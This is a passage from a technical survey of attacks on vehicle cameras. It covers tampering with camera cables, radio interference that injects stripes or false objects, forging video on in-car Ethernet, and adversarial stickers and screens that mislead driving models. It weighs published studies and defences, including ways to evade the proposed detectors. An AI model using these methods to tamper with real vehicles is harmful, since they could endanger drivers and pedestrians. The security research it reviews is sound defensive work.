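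*How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles* (Rai, 2026) describes a test rig that GM's engineers built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. The rig connects to the car's computer in place of a production camera and sends it video that the rig generates and packs into valid CSI-2. On command, it can freeze the picture, drop rows or change pixels, and the engineers can repeat a test down to the exact frame. It can also send deliberately wrong error-checking codes to test whether the computer detects them, or calculate correct codes when a test needs them.

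GM built the rig to find faults, not to attack cars. Real cameras can't produce most of these errors on demand, so engineers previously had to wait for a rare fault or disturb the cables by hand. The tests take place in a laboratory, on GM's own computers, which are set up to work with the rig. Rai doesn't report any effect on a driving model. The rig alters video it generates itself, whereas an attacker who wanted to make subtle changes would have to receive the real camera's images, alter them and send them on. The rig outputs CSI-2, so an attacker connecting partway along a coaxial cable would also need serializer and deserializer chips.

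Even so, the rig is good evidence that a synthetic source can pass for a camera if it follows the format correctly. The rig alters each packet in the same clock cycle that the packet's bytes leave the video generator, so the change adds no delay. Hardware on the link could therefore write altered pixels fast enough, at least if they come from a stored pattern or a prepared video.

A prepared video would have to match the car's speed and steering and roughly agree with the other cameras' footage, or the driving software might detect a fault. A stored perturbation avoids this problem because it is added to the live camera feed. But the attacker would have to compute it for raw sensor data, in which each pixel records only one colour, rather than for the finished image.

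An attacker must also make the new hardware work with the existing system. The camera and the computer need power and a working control channel, and the computer may require valid replies when it configures the sensor. GMSL and FPD-Link chips each work only with chips from their own family. The serializer described in Texas Instruments' *DS90UB935-Q1 FPD-Link III 3Gbps Serializer With CSI-2 Interface* can also detect line faults and measure voltage and temperature, so a poor connection might trigger a warning. But none of this requires secrets known only to the car maker. The chips are sold commercially, and compatible ones should become easier to find as GMSL opens up. Harrell reports that several chip makers are already developing compatible products.

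The main obstacle is therefore still time alone with each car the attackers target. But they may not have to be there during the attack, since the installed hardware could contain a radio or activate at a particular place or time. Marchiori and colleagues' phrase "a great barrier" seems fair for a stranger in the street, but less so for a mechanic, a fleet employee or a thief who has had the car overnight.

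### Changing the camera's settings

Software on the driving computer uses the control channel to adjust the camera. For example, it has to change the exposure when the car enters a tunnel. Malicious software with the same permissions could make the picture too dark or too bright to use. Texas Instruments' serializer can write-protect the control channel, which might limit such changes, but the computer still has to control the camera in normal use.

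An intruder can't insert a false pedestrian this way, because the control channel carries settings and the camera doesn't need to accept images through it. The attack would likely make the camera unavailable, which could still be dangerous in a car with no other sensor covering the same part of the road.

An intruder with this much control may also be able to alter the frames in the driving computer's memory, after they leave the cable. If so, changing the settings would be useful mainly because it is simple and could pass for an ordinary camera fault. The cable doesn't protect the camera feed from the computer it connects to.

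### Radio interference

An attacker can disturb the image without opening the car's wiring. Wires and circuit tracks act as antennas, so a strong radio signal nearby can add a voltage to the signal they carry. On the wire between sensor and processor, the image is already digital, and interference typically damages whole packets. Inside the sensor, each pixel's brightness is still an analog voltage, and interference can change it before the sensor converts it to a number.

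Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *GlitchHiker*, studied the effect on the wire. For years, owners of phones, webcams and hobby cameras had complained of purple stripes across their pictures. To find the cause, the researchers held a probe over different parts of a camera while shielding the rest. The stripes appeared only when the probe was over the line carrying the image data.

The error-checking codes are part of the explanation. On the Raspberry Pi, the small hobby computer used in this work, the receiver discards any row that arrives damaged and writes the next good row in its place. The sensor's colour filters alternate, with blue and green in one row and green and red in the next. After one lost row, the processor interprets green pixels as red or blue, and red and blue pixels as green, which usually makes the picture purple. A second lost row restores the correct order. Two short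 bursts of interference therefore produce a purple stripe between them, and the attacker can choose its position and width by timing the bursts.

Jiang and colleagues produced such stripes on all eight cameras they tried: three hobby boards, two dashcams, a home security camera, an access-control camera and a phone. Their laboratory equipment included a signal generator, a power amplifier and an oscilloscope to synchronize the bursts with the frames. Its maximum range was between 1.5 and 8.2 centimetres, depending on the camera. A directional antenna extended this to just over 30 centimetres for a hobby camera.

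They then showed 100 street images to three of the cameras, added one stripe to each picture and ran four object detectors on the results. The attack succeeded in 82.7 to 98.5 percent of attempts, depending on the detector. On average, it hid an object in 77.2 percent of attempts, created one in 60.0 percent and changed an object's label in 27.8 percent.

These rates are high partly because an attempt counted as a success if even one object in the picture disappeared, appeared or changed. The attacker couldn't choose which object, so in a busy street it could be the car in front or a parked car 80 metres away. Jiang and colleagues did produce a few chosen results under ideal conditions, such as hiding a particular truck, but they list serious obstacles to doing so in practice. The attacker would have to see the camera's output, work out suitable stripes in real time and synchronize them precisely.

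They also built a battery-powered device for less than $40. It was under 15 centimetres long and 6 wide, and they could trigger it over Bluetooth. They attached it to the back of a dashcam in a vehicle and ran one of the detectors on the dashcam's pictures. The detector missed cars, detected people who weren't there and classified a car as a boat. They suggest that an attacker could attach such a device while a car is being washed or serviced, which would take much less time than splicing a cable.

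None of the eight cameras was a car's built-in driving camera, and none used a serializer link. Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, later cited the work as showing that attackers could place a device "as small as a credit card" near a car's cameras and trigger it while the car was in operation. That overstates the result, because the device was larger than a credit card, the camera was a dashcam, and its footage did not control the car.

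A built-in camera may be harder to disturb. The outer conductor of a coaxial cable shields the inner one, GMSL3 can correct some transmission errors, and A-PHY can also resend damaged packets. But these measures protect only the long cable. Between the sensor and the serializer, the image travels as ordinary CSI-2 over a short stretch of circuit board, and the link's error correction can't recover a row lost there. The camera's housing would have to protect that stretch, and Jiang and colleagues found that the shielding in their commercial cameras was less effective than they had expected. Only tests on real car cameras can show how much these protections help.

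### Interference inside the sensor

In *GhostShot* (2025), Ren, Jiang and colleagues came much closer to drawing on the image. They added chosen shapes, shades and colours by varying the strength and timing of a radio signal as the sensor read out its pixels. The attack worked on all 15 commercial cameras they tested, in their original metal cases. In one test, they added cars and people to 60 dark backgrounds. Three object detectors found the false cars in 96.7 to 100 percent of cases and the false people every time.

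All 15 cameras had CCD sensors, an older type that sends the charge from its pixels one after another through a shared output circuit. Most current cameras use CMOS sensors, which convert the signals differently, and Ren and colleagues saw no similar effect in them. The result therefore matters for microscopes and industrial cameras that still use CCDs, but it doesn't show that an attacker could add a fake pedestrian to the image from a typical car camera.

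CMOS sensors are also vulnerable. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed an antenna about 5 centimetres from a CMOS camera's cable and used a 3-watt amplifier. Transparent red, green and blue bands spread across the picture, with no lost packets. The researchers conclude that the signal very probably affected the sensor's pixels directly, even though the antenna was beside the cable, but they hadn't yet established the exact mechanism.

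They photographed 93 street scenes displayed on a screen, with and without the interference, and tested six detectors. The interference reduced the share of real objects that each detector found, but by very different amounts. The largest drop was from 71.9 to 51.3 percent, while Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage detector, barely changed, from 74.2 to 73.5 percent. The bands were much less precise than the false cars in *GhostShot*.

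Error-checking codes do not detect interference inside the sensor, because the sensor calculates them from pixel values that have already been altered. A message authentication code would not detect it either, since it can confirm that the image was not altered after leaving the sensor, but not that the sensor measured the light correctly.

### What interference could do to driving

Distance limits all of these attacks. Ren and colleagues ran their main tests at 7 centimetres and measured an effect that weakened with distance out to 60 centimetres. They estimate that the power needed grows with the square of the distance. By that rule, which is only rough so close to an antenna, moving from 7 centimetres to 7 metres would take 10,000 times the power with the same equipment. A better antenna would reduce this, but for now the transmitter would practically have to travel on or in the car. The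 attacker would not need to open the car's wiring but would still have to get very close to the camera.

Liao and colleagues simulated the purple stripes to test their effect on software made for driving, because producing the real effect thousands of times is slow and expensive. To check the simulation, they copied the stripes from 300 real attack images onto clean versions of the same pictures, then compared how much the real and simulated images harmed a dozen detectors. They found no statistically significant difference. The simulation therefore seems reasonable, though a test with so few detectors doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

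They then used 10,000 driving images and three models that detect vehicles and mark the drivable part of the road. The table gives the loss relative to each model's normal score, averaged over the three models. The ranges cover different weather, times of day and types of road.

| Stripes per image | Loss in vehicle detection | Loss in marking drivable road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | 8–22% | 1–3% |
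| 7 to 12 | 34–53% | 5–8% |
| 13 to 20 | 56–71% | 11–14% |

Vehicle detection suffered most on highways, where cars also drive fastest. The smaller losses in the last column can still matter, because in some images the model marked oncoming lanes as safe to drive in.

These tests measured single images, and no car responded to the errors. Sahu and colleagues' simulator tests, which included coloured stripes, suggest that the damage can affect steering and braking. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) treats the position and width of each stripe as something an attacker can optimize to confuse software that follows objects from frame to frame. The interference in that work is also simulated. A real attacker would have to place the stripes just as precisely in the images from a moving car's camera, and none of these studies has done this.

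Car makers already test electronics for resistance to ordinary interference, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* that meeting those standards isn't enough to protect against a deliberate signal. They propose detecting such a signal with pixels that many sensors already shield from light, which the camera uses to set its black level. These pixels' values should hardly change, so the system can raise an alarm if interference pushes them above a threshold.

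An attacker who wants to change a large part of the picture has to affect many rows, and each row is another chance to get caught. If the chance of escaping detection in one row is *p*, and the rows are roughly independent, the chance of escaping in *r* rows is

pʳ

With *p* at 90 percent, an attacker who alters 50 rows would escape only about 0.5 percent of the time.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the idea on hobby cameras, with antennas 5 to 20 centimetres away and 1 to 5 watts of power. At the best setting, the rates of false alarms and missed attacks were both 2.7 percent, which is good for such a cheap method. But if that false alarm rate applied to each frame, a car whose camera records 20 frames a second would get a false alarm about every two seconds, and faster cameras would produce more. The car would therefore need a stricter threshold, or would have to wait for several suspicious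 frames in a row before raising an alarm.

The method also works only against interference. Someone who spliced another video source into the cable could send normal black pixels along with the false image.

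## Cameras on the car's Ethernet network

An Ethernet camera is wired too, but its cable leads to a switch that may also connect other ECUs. The camera splits each frame into packets and marks each packet with the camera's address. The driving computer has no dedicated input for each camera, so it usually has only that address to identify where an image came from.

An intruder who has taken over another ECU on the same network can forge packets with the camera's address. They may also be able to mislead the camera and the driving computer about each other's addresses, so that both send their traffic through the compromised ECU. This would make the intruder a man-in-the-middle without touching the camera or its cable.

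Car makers can restrict this by dividing the network into separate virtual networks, or by having the switch accept the camera's address only from the camera's own port. But both protections depend on settings, and an intruder may find a mistake in them or take over the switch. Electronic Specifier's *Extending Ethernet to the Edge of software-defined vehicles* (2026) presents it as an advantage that software can send a camera's video to a different computer, or to several at once, without rewiring. Someone who gained control of the network settings could probably redirect the video too.

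### How common Ethernet cameras are

BMW has built cars with Ethernet cameras since 2013, starting with its surround-view system, which shows the driver the area around the car. Matheus (2020), of BMW, says the wiring was significantly cheaper than the serializer links the company had used before. Those Ethernet links carry only 100 Mbit/s, so the cameras must compress their images.

The cameras that a driving model depends on often produce several gigabits per second of uncompressed video, and most of them still seem to use serializer links instead of Ethernet. *The Technical Challenges and Solutions for Asymmetric Ethernet Communication Systems* (Tazebay, 2025) lists GMSL, FPD-Link and A-PHY as camera links and describes multi-gigabit Ethernet as "mainly for backbone", meaning the connections between a car's main computers. In July 2026, Electronic Specifier also described high-data-rate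 cameras as still using point-to-point links outside the Ethernet network. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Auto Ethernet 10BASE-T1S Steps Up, With Tbps On The Horizon* (2026), David Fritz of the design-software company Siemens EDA estimates that about 90 percent of a car's Ethernet runs between a gateway and the central computer.

AI Online reports that the research firm TechInsights expects the average car to go from 11 Ethernet ports to 27 by 2030, with 2.5 Gbit/s links becoming more common for cameras and other sensors. TechInsights also expects the use of serializer links to grow. The forecast counts all Ethernet ports, so it doesn't show how many cameras will use them.

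Zonal designs might be expected to speed this up, because their local computers connect to the central one over Ethernet. But Matheus (2023), in *What Does the Evolution to Zonal Architecture Need?*, a presentation supported by engineers from Ford, GM, Honda and Hyundai, said that car makers were leaving cameras out of their zonal networks "for now". The presentation gave three reasons:

- Car makers were introducing zones one function at a time, starting with those that need little data.
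- Fast automotive Ethernet wasn't mature enough when they had to choose.
- Serializer links were cheaper for this purpose than anything else.

It also forecast that the change would come in steps and that some Ethernet cameras would permanently keep a direct cable to the computer. But *Automotive system view requirements for networked video* (Gollob, 2024), which had supporters from Toyota and Hyundai, gave the long-term aim as carrying camera video over the main vehicle network.

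The timetable is less clear. In July 2023, the standards body IEEE began work on an Ethernet standard for cameras, with a high data rate from the camera and a low one back to it. The IEEE 802.3dm Task Force's *IEEE Draft P802.3dm/D2.1* (2026) was still unapproved. Matheus (2024), in *Reaching for the stars*, estimates that a new link standard typically takes eight to ten years to reach its first production car. Counting from 2023, that would be between 2031 and 2033.

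Some cameras may move to Ethernet sooner. Chips that convert a camera's output to Ethernet at 2.5 to 10 Gbit/s already exist. By late 2024, BMW was testing ASA-ML for series production, according to a separate talk by Matheus (2024). ASA-ML is a standard for serializer links, and one version of it carries Ethernet packets.

Images from a camera with a serializer link can also travel over a shared network. Eaker, of Texas Instruments, describes zone modules that combine the data from several cameras and send it to the central computer over Ethernet. In that design, the dedicated cable protects the images only as far as the zone module.

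### Replacing a rear-view camera's video

*Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras* (2025), by the security company PlaxidityX (formerly Argus), describes an attack on a rear-view camera used in production cars. The company didn't name the camera's brand. Its researchers connected the camera to a computer running two virtual machines (simulated computers). One represented the ECU that receives the video, and the other represented a compromised ECU on the same network.

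The camera sent its video as a rapid series of JPEG images, each split into packets. The researchers first made the video useless by inserting false end-of-image markers, which caused the receiver to drop the rest of each image. They then tried to replace the live video with a recording. When they sent the recording alongside the live video, the two interfered, so they sent the camera a command to stop, played the recording and then restarted the camera.

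This worked because the camera accepted commands from any sender, and the receiver accepted any packet with the camera's address and didn't properly check the timestamps. To write frames, the attacker only needed control of one ECU on the right network. The attack didn't require an adversarial perturbation, any knowledge of a driving model or a fast computer.

PlaxidityX's demonstration is better evidence about the camera than about the rest of the car. The camera was a production part, but the receiver was a virtual machine, and a real ECU might check the video more carefully. The attacker also had access to the camera's network from the start, and no driving model used the video.

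### A surround-view system from a BMW

Yeo, Garbelini and colleagues, in *AEVisionLab*, used more of a real car's electronics. For about $8,000, they assembled a BMW 3 Series surround-view system in a laboratory, from commercially available car parts that included:

- four cameras
- the camera controller, which manages their video
- the head unit, which runs the entertainment system
- the body domain controller, which acts as a gateway between the other two computers.

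Each camera has its own Ethernet cable to the camera controller. The researchers placed their workstation between the cameras and the controller. Doing this in a car would require physical access or a compromised device at one end of the cable. The workstation added a median delay of less than half a millisecond, compared with 33 milliseconds between frames, and the delay had no visible effect on the video.

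From there, they delayed the rear camera's video by three seconds, long enough for a reversing driver to hit something that had only just appeared behind the car. They also stopped the front camera with a forged request while the other three cameras kept running. They tried each attack only several times, and it worked every time.

Changing what the video showed was harder. The researchers could turn the live picture grey or change its brightness by altering the tables that the receiver uses to decompress each image. To add an object, they had to decompress the image, draw the object and recompress the image. They drew a traffic cone into 250 recorded frames and made it grow as the car approached, but they couldn't do this live. The median times were 12 milliseconds to extract an image, 47 to decompress it, 67 to add the cone and 28 to recompress it, a total of 154 milliseconds, or nearly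 five frame intervals.

They did this on a laptop processor, and faster hardware or better software could shorten the time considerably. Compression still makes the attack harder, because the attacker would have to decompress the image before adding even a stored perturbation, which takes only one addition per pixel value.

One attack by Yeo and colleagues failed, and this may be the most useful result for judging a remote break-in. From the head unit's position on the network, they tried to make the passenger-side camera send its video to the head unit. Their forged message passed through the gateway and reached the camera controller, which didn't forward it to the camera. They couldn't tell whether the controller filters such messages or keeps its connections separate internally.

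So a camera can use Ethernet and still be fairly well isolated. In this BMW system, an intruder in the head unit would probably have to take over the camera controller before altering the video. That may be possible, since the researchers intercepted and altered other messages travelling to and from the controller. But they don't know what those messages do, and none gave access to the video.

### Forging a stop sign

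In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) study an attack on a forward-facing camera connected to the car's Ethernet network. They assume that the intruder has taken over an exposed ECU on that network but has no access to the CAN bus and no physical access to the car. The intruder tries to make the car stop by adding a false stop sign or red light to the video.

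The test car was a Kia Niro with additional equipment. An Ethernet switch connected its cameras, radars and lidar to a PC running experimental driver-assistance software. The front camera used GigE Vision, a protocol for sending video from industrial cameras over Ethernet. According to Analog Devices' *Gigabit Multimedia Serial Link Cameras as an Alternative to GigE Vision Cameras*, a single GigE Vision camera can plug straight into a computer, but several cameras need a switch.

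The camera sent raw pixels row by row. Each frame of 1936 × 1216 pixels filled 263 packets, averaging 4.6 rows per packet. Under GigE Vision, the receiving software has to check whether packets and frames arrive in the right order. The camera maker's default software didn't check, but a MATLAB toolbox for receiving frames reported an error when it received old ones.

Peri and Wool built a tool that altered the video in three ways:

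- Full-frame injection stops the camera briefly and sends complete, prepared frames that contain the sign.
- Stripe injection replaces a band of rows. The forged packets arrive before the camera's own packets for the same part of the frame, and the receiver uses the forged ones.
- Patch injection also replaces a band of rows, but copies the band from the previous real frame and adds only the sign. The rest of the picture looks almost unchanged.

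An object detector needed a band of 135 rows, about a ninth of the picture, to recognize the false stop sign reliably, but only 65 rows for the red light.

These methods mostly avoid the time limit that makes per-frame perturbations difficult. Peri and Wool assume that the intruder can't capture the current frame, alter it and send it on in time, so the tool uses prepared images or the previous frame. The intruder doesn't need the driving model's parameters either, because any model that recognizes real stop signs should also recognize a good picture of one.

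Peri and Wool ran MobileNet, an off-the-shelf object detector, on the altered video. They assumed, but didn't test, that the car would stop if the detector found a sign. They ran the attack tool on the PC connected to the camera, without first breaking into another ECU. The production cameras tested by PlaxidityX and by Yeo and colleagues send compressed images over a different protocol, so the tool would need changes to work on them.

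Peri and Wool also assume that a car will act on a confident detection from a single camera, even if its other sensors don't confirm it. This is plausible for a stop sign, which radar can't read. A car with a second forward camera or a detailed map might detect the conflict, but whether it would ignore the sign depends on its software.

### Detecting the forged images

Peri and Wool first tried to detect the attacks without changing how the camera works. Some of their detectors checked the data sent with each frame, such as its number, size and timestamp. Others checked the picture itself. One raised an alarm if two successive frames were almost identical, another if the overall colours changed too much, and a third if it couldn't match corners and other distinctive points between frames.

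Together, these detectors easily caught a crude attack that repeated the same picture of a stop sign, because the timestamps were wrong, the pictures were identical and the scene changed abruptly when the attack started and ended. But an intruder who reads the real traffic can copy its numbering and timing, and then only the pictures can reveal the attack.

The researchers tested the colour and matching-point detectors on 10,000 pairs of frames from their own car and 100,000 pairs from BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos. Both detectors did well against full-frame injection. On the car's footage, the colour detector correctly separated all the frames with a false stop sign from the real ones. Full frames with a red light were harder to detect. To miss fewer than 1 percent of them, the detector had to raise false alarms on more than 5 percent of normal frames. At 20 frames a second,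 that would be at least one false alarm every second.

The matching-point detector did very poorly against stripes because most of the points lay outside the altered rows. The colour detector's performance was still acceptable. Neither detector did better than chance against patches in the public videos. The colour detector had some success with stop-sign patches in the car's own footage, but that footage came from daytime drives around one university in spring. The public videos cover much more varied conditions, so they are probably the better guide.

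A small patch is hard to detect because it barely changes the picture's overall colours or motion. A false stop sign only needs to be as large as a real one, and real ones also appear suddenly from behind trees and lorries.

### Varying the width of each frame

Peri and Wool then proposed a defence that makes the camera's output less predictable. For each new frame, a separate device requests a randomly chosen width from the camera. With *b* random bits per frame, there are 2ᵇ possible widths. The width must be even because of the sensor's colour filter, so two bits allow 1936, 1934, 1932 or 1930 pixels. Even with three bits, the picture loses at most 14 columns.

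If the intruder sends a full frame of the wrong width, the device can detect the mismatch. Sending only a stripe or patch doesn't change the frame's stated width, but rows of the wrong length still distort the forged image. The receiver fills the picture row by row, so if the intruder's rows are two pixels too long, each row starts two pixels further to the side than the one above. Over 135 rows, this shifts the bottom of the stop sign by about 270 pixels relative to the top. The colours can also change, and one of the distorted signs turned green.

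A patch taken from the previous frame has the right width with probability

p = 1/2ᵇ

Peri and Wool assume that the driving software must recognize the sign for as long as the car takes to stop, which they put at 2.58 to 5.25 seconds. At 20 frames a second, the shortest stop takes 52 frames, and the patch has to match in every one of them. If the frames are independent, the expected number of attempts before *r* successes in a row is

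E = 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pʳ

For one random bit, p is 1/2 and r is 52, so

E = 2⁵³ − 1 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ frames

At 20 frames a second, that takes about 14 million years, or roughly 15 million in Peri and Wool's figures.

This enormous number depends heavily on the 52 frames. If the driving software committed to stopping after five frames, or a quarter of a second, the same formula would give an expected wait of 3 seconds with one bit, 68 seconds with two and 31 minutes with three. A car maker would therefore need to know how briefly a sign can appear and still trigger braking.

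The defence is also weaker against full frames. The camera sometimes applies a new width one frame late, so the detector accepts either of the last two widths it requested. A forged frame of fixed width escapes detection unless it differs from both:

p = 1 − (1 − 1/2ᵇ)²

With one bit, this is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The formula then gives about 12.6 million frames, and the expected wait falls from millions of years to about a week.

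The real detector did somewhat worse than the theory predicts. Peri and Wool tested it on the road in May and June 2024, by day and night, in the city and on highways. With one bit, it detected 16 to 19 percent of forged frames, compared with 25 percent in theory. The gap matters a lot when the intruder must succeed 52 times in a row. The table applies their formula to both the theoretical and the measured rates.

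| Random bits per frame | Forged frames that escape, in theory | Expected wait | Forged frames that escaped in tests | Expected wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 7 days | 83% | 66 minutes |
| 2 | 44% | 13 billion years | 57% | 22,000 years |
| 3 | 23% | 10²⁴ years | 27% | 10²¹ years |

The formula also ignores the dependence between successive frames. Two successive checks share one of the requested widths, so if one frame escapes detection, the next is more likely to escape too. Allowing for this reduces the theoretical wait with one bit from a week to about five hours. With two bits, the wait is still about 13,000 years. One bit is therefore too few against full frames, but two or three are enough if stopping the car really takes 52 frames.

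An intruder also can't keep trying unnoticed. At the theoretical rate for one bit, the detector would raise about five alarms a second during a full-frame attack. If the car responds by ignoring the camera, the intruder can't insert a stop sign but has still deprived the car of that camera's images.

In the tests against three random bits, the longest undetected attack was a full-frame attack that lasted 0.2 seconds, with a probability of about 0.2 percent. An attack would need to last 2.58 seconds to stop the car. The longest successful stripe and patch attacks lasted 0.15 seconds. Peri and Wool recorded at 5 frames a second and converted the results to 20 frames a second, so the 0.2 seconds represents four frames that lasted 0.8 seconds in the test. They injected the full frames while driving but added the stripes and patches to the recordings afterwards.

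An intruder who knows about the defence can defeat it by reading the width requests. With three bits there are only eight widths, so the intruder could prepare a version of the sign for each and send the one that matches the request. Peri and Wool acknowledge this, but assume that the intruder can't monitor the channel that carries commands to the camera. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their own full-frame attack, which uses the same channel to stop the camera.

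The distortion also depends on the camera sending raw pixels in rows. Peri and Wool leave compressed video to future work, so the defence isn't ready for cameras like those that PlaxidityX and Yeo's team tested. Peri and Wool agree that cryptographic authentication would protect the video more fully, but consider it much more complex to add.

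## Deceiving the camera from outside the car

An attacker can also deceive the cameras without touching the car, by changing the scene in front of them. If someone holds up a printed stop sign beside the road, the camera records it correctly and the cable delivers the image unaltered. The attacker doesn't need access to the wiring or the software, so even a perfectly secured camera link doesn't prevent this attack.

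However, an attacker outside the car has much less control than one who can write frames and set every pixel value. The outside attacker can only choose what to print, display or shine, and the weather, the road and the car's movement all affect what reaches the sensor.

### Patterns that work from many viewpoints

A digital perturbation fits frames that the attacker already has. A printed pattern has to work in frames that the camera hasn't recorded yet, while the sign grows in the picture and the angle and light change. Attackers therefore optimize the pattern over many simulated views, a method known as expectation over transformation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give the general form of such attacks, which in slightly simplified notation is

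choose p to minimize E[ L(M(p, O, s, B)) ], with s drawn from S

Here *p* is the pattern, *O* is the object that carries it (such as a stop sign), *s* is the object's size in pixels and *B* is the background. The function *M* puts the pattern on the object, scales the object to size *s* and places it in the background. The loss *L* is small when the detector makes the mistake the attacker wants, and *E* is the average over all the views. The attacker can't compute that average exactly, so they estimate it from *N* random views:

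E[L] ≈ (1/N) Σₙ L(M(p, O, sₙ, Bₙ))

At each step, the attacker's software samples some views, computes how the average loss responds to each colour value in the pattern, and adjusts the pattern accordingly. The views can also vary in brightness, angle and blur. The method resembles the search for a universal perturbation, but the change stays on one object instead of covering the whole frame.

A printed pattern usually has to be much more visible than a digital perturbation, partly because it covers so little of the picture. In a frame of 1936 × 1216 pixels, a sign 50 pixels across covers about 0.1 percent of the area. If every pixel mattered equally, getting the same effect as a full-frame perturbation would mean changing each pixel on the sign more than 900 times as much. The real ratio is much smaller, because pixels on the sign matter far more than average to a sign detector. But a change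 of 2 or 8 levels out of 255 would rarely be enough, and ink, sunlight and sensor noise can easily alter the colours by more than that.

Fine detail doesn't help an attacker either, because when a sign is only 30 pixels wide, the camera blends neighbouring details and only large, high-contrast shapes remain.

A pattern also tends to work less well when it has to work over a wider range of distances. Wang, Luo and colleagues optimized one attack for signs between 30 and 100 pixels in size, and again for signs between 30 and 416 pixels. In simulation, the first version hid the sign in 70.5 percent of cases on average, and the second in 51.9 percent.

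### Tape on a speed-limit sign

Attacks of this kind have worked on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently misled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to the recognition model.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a later, better-known demonstration. Researchers at the security company first designed stickers to fool their own webcam-based sign classifier. The stickers also worked on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read signs with a camera system supplied by Mobileye. The researchers then reduced the stickers to one strip of black tape, about 5 centimetres long, on the 3 of a 35 mph sign, and the cars read the sign as 85 mph.

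By that point, the attack hardly needed an optimized pattern. The attacker needed a few moments at the sign, but no contact with the car and no knowledge of the model's parameters. Many people who saw the sign didn't notice the change.

The tape could also affect the car's speed, but only if the driver unknowingly set the cruise control from the altered sign. The first version of Tesla's adaptive cruise control let a driver double-tap a lever to set the speed from the last sign. When a McAfee researcher did this, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the researcher braked well before it got there. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera didn't misread the sign, though McAfee described its tests of that camera as very limited.

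Fortune (2020) quoted Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee team, as saying that real attacks of this kind were "quite improbable" until truly autonomous vehicles existed. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, so this is less reassuring than it was. But the demonstration used a camera that was already old in 2020, so it is poor evidence of how today's driving models would behave.

### Steering another car with a screen

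A screen on the back of another vehicle can stay in a car's view for a whole trip, while a sticker on a sign can affect the car only as it passes the sign. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such a screen to lead a simulated self-driving car off its planned route to a destination the attacker chose.

The attacker computes five patterns in advance: two to steer the target left, two to steer it right and one to keep it going straight. The attacker's vehicle then drives about 12 metres ahead of the target, while a rear-facing camera measures the target's position and heading. If the target doesn't turn enough, the attacker's software switches to a pattern that should make it turn more.

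This feedback is necessary because the driving model keeps trying to return to its own route. At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive gives it 1,200 chances to do so. A pattern that works in most views could still lose the target at an intersection, so Sun and colleagues optimized each one for bad conditions instead of average ones:

choose p to minimize the maximum of L(p, b, c) over b and c

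Here *b* is a limited change to the background, and *c* is a limited change to the model's other inputs, such as navigation commands. The software alternates between improving the pattern and choosing conditions in which it works less well.

Sun and colleagues tested two end-to-end driving models, SimLingo and TCP, in the CARLA simulator. They chose 39 false routes with one to three intersections, and at each intersection the false route went in a different direction from the planned one. Each model reached the attacker's destination on 34 of the 39 routes. The attack succeeded on 12 of the 13 routes with one intersection for SimLingo and all 13 for TCP, but on only 10 of the 13 routes with three intersections for each model.

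Some of the failures came from simulator crashes. In others, red lights, other traffic or narrow roads kept the attacker's vehicle from staying in position. In a separate test of 14 combinations of weather and light on one route, the attack failed in three: heavy rain at noon, heavy rain at sunset, and a cloudy sunset, when light reflecting off the back of the attacker's vehicle changed the pattern's colours.

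The main tests assumed that the attacker had the driving model's parameters. Sun and colleagues also computed patterns for one version of TCP and tried them on two other versions, on four routes each. The target completed the false route in six of the eight runs, and 79 and 89 percent of it in the other two. This suggests that a software update wouldn't necessarily stop the attack, but it's weak evidence that the attack would work on a manufacturer's secret model, which may have little in common with TCP.

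The patterns also didn't control the steering very reliably. After the attacker switched patterns, SimLingo's steering changed in the intended direction 73 percent of the time and TCP's 78 percent, while random changes would be right about half the time. Sun and colleagues don't report simulated runs with a blank screen, which would have shown how often the models simply follow the vehicle ahead.

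The physical test used two small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The target car was set to drive straight, and without a pattern its average steering angle was within 1.4 degrees of zero. A left pattern changed the average to 20.5 degrees left, and right patterns changed it to between 10 and 13 degrees right. This shows that the patterns work through a real screen and a real camera. But the model car didn't have to navigate to a destination, and nobody has shown that the attack can divert a full-size car.

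Sun and colleagues tried one defence, a filter that smooths areas of strong contrast. It reduced the number of successful diversions from 13 to 9 out of 14 short routes, but in four of the five routes where the attack failed, it failed only in the last 2 percent of the route. Comparing the car's satellite position with its planned route would probably be more useful, since the screen can't change either. The comparison should reveal the first wrong turn, although the car would also need to distinguish an attack from an ordinary detour.

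### Stripes that falsify distance

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, shrinks with distance:

Z = f · b / d

*Z* is the distance to the object, *f* the focal length in pixels, *b* the distance between the lenses and *d* the disparity in pixels. To find *d*, the software takes a small area of the left image and searches the same row of the right image for the best match.

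A repeating pattern can make that search ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this with a matching cost *C(x, d)*, which is low when the area around pixel *x* matches well at disparity *d*. If the pattern repeats every *s* pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for every whole number n

Suppose the lenses are 12 centimetres apart and the focal length is 1,000 pixels. An object 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels match almost as well, so the software may place the object at 15 or 7.5 metres instead.

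In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can control the error quite finely by exploiting how stereo cameras sample pixels and align their two images. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The formula would suggest a larger error in the "farther" direction, since reducing the disparity by one stripe changes the distance more than increasing it by one.

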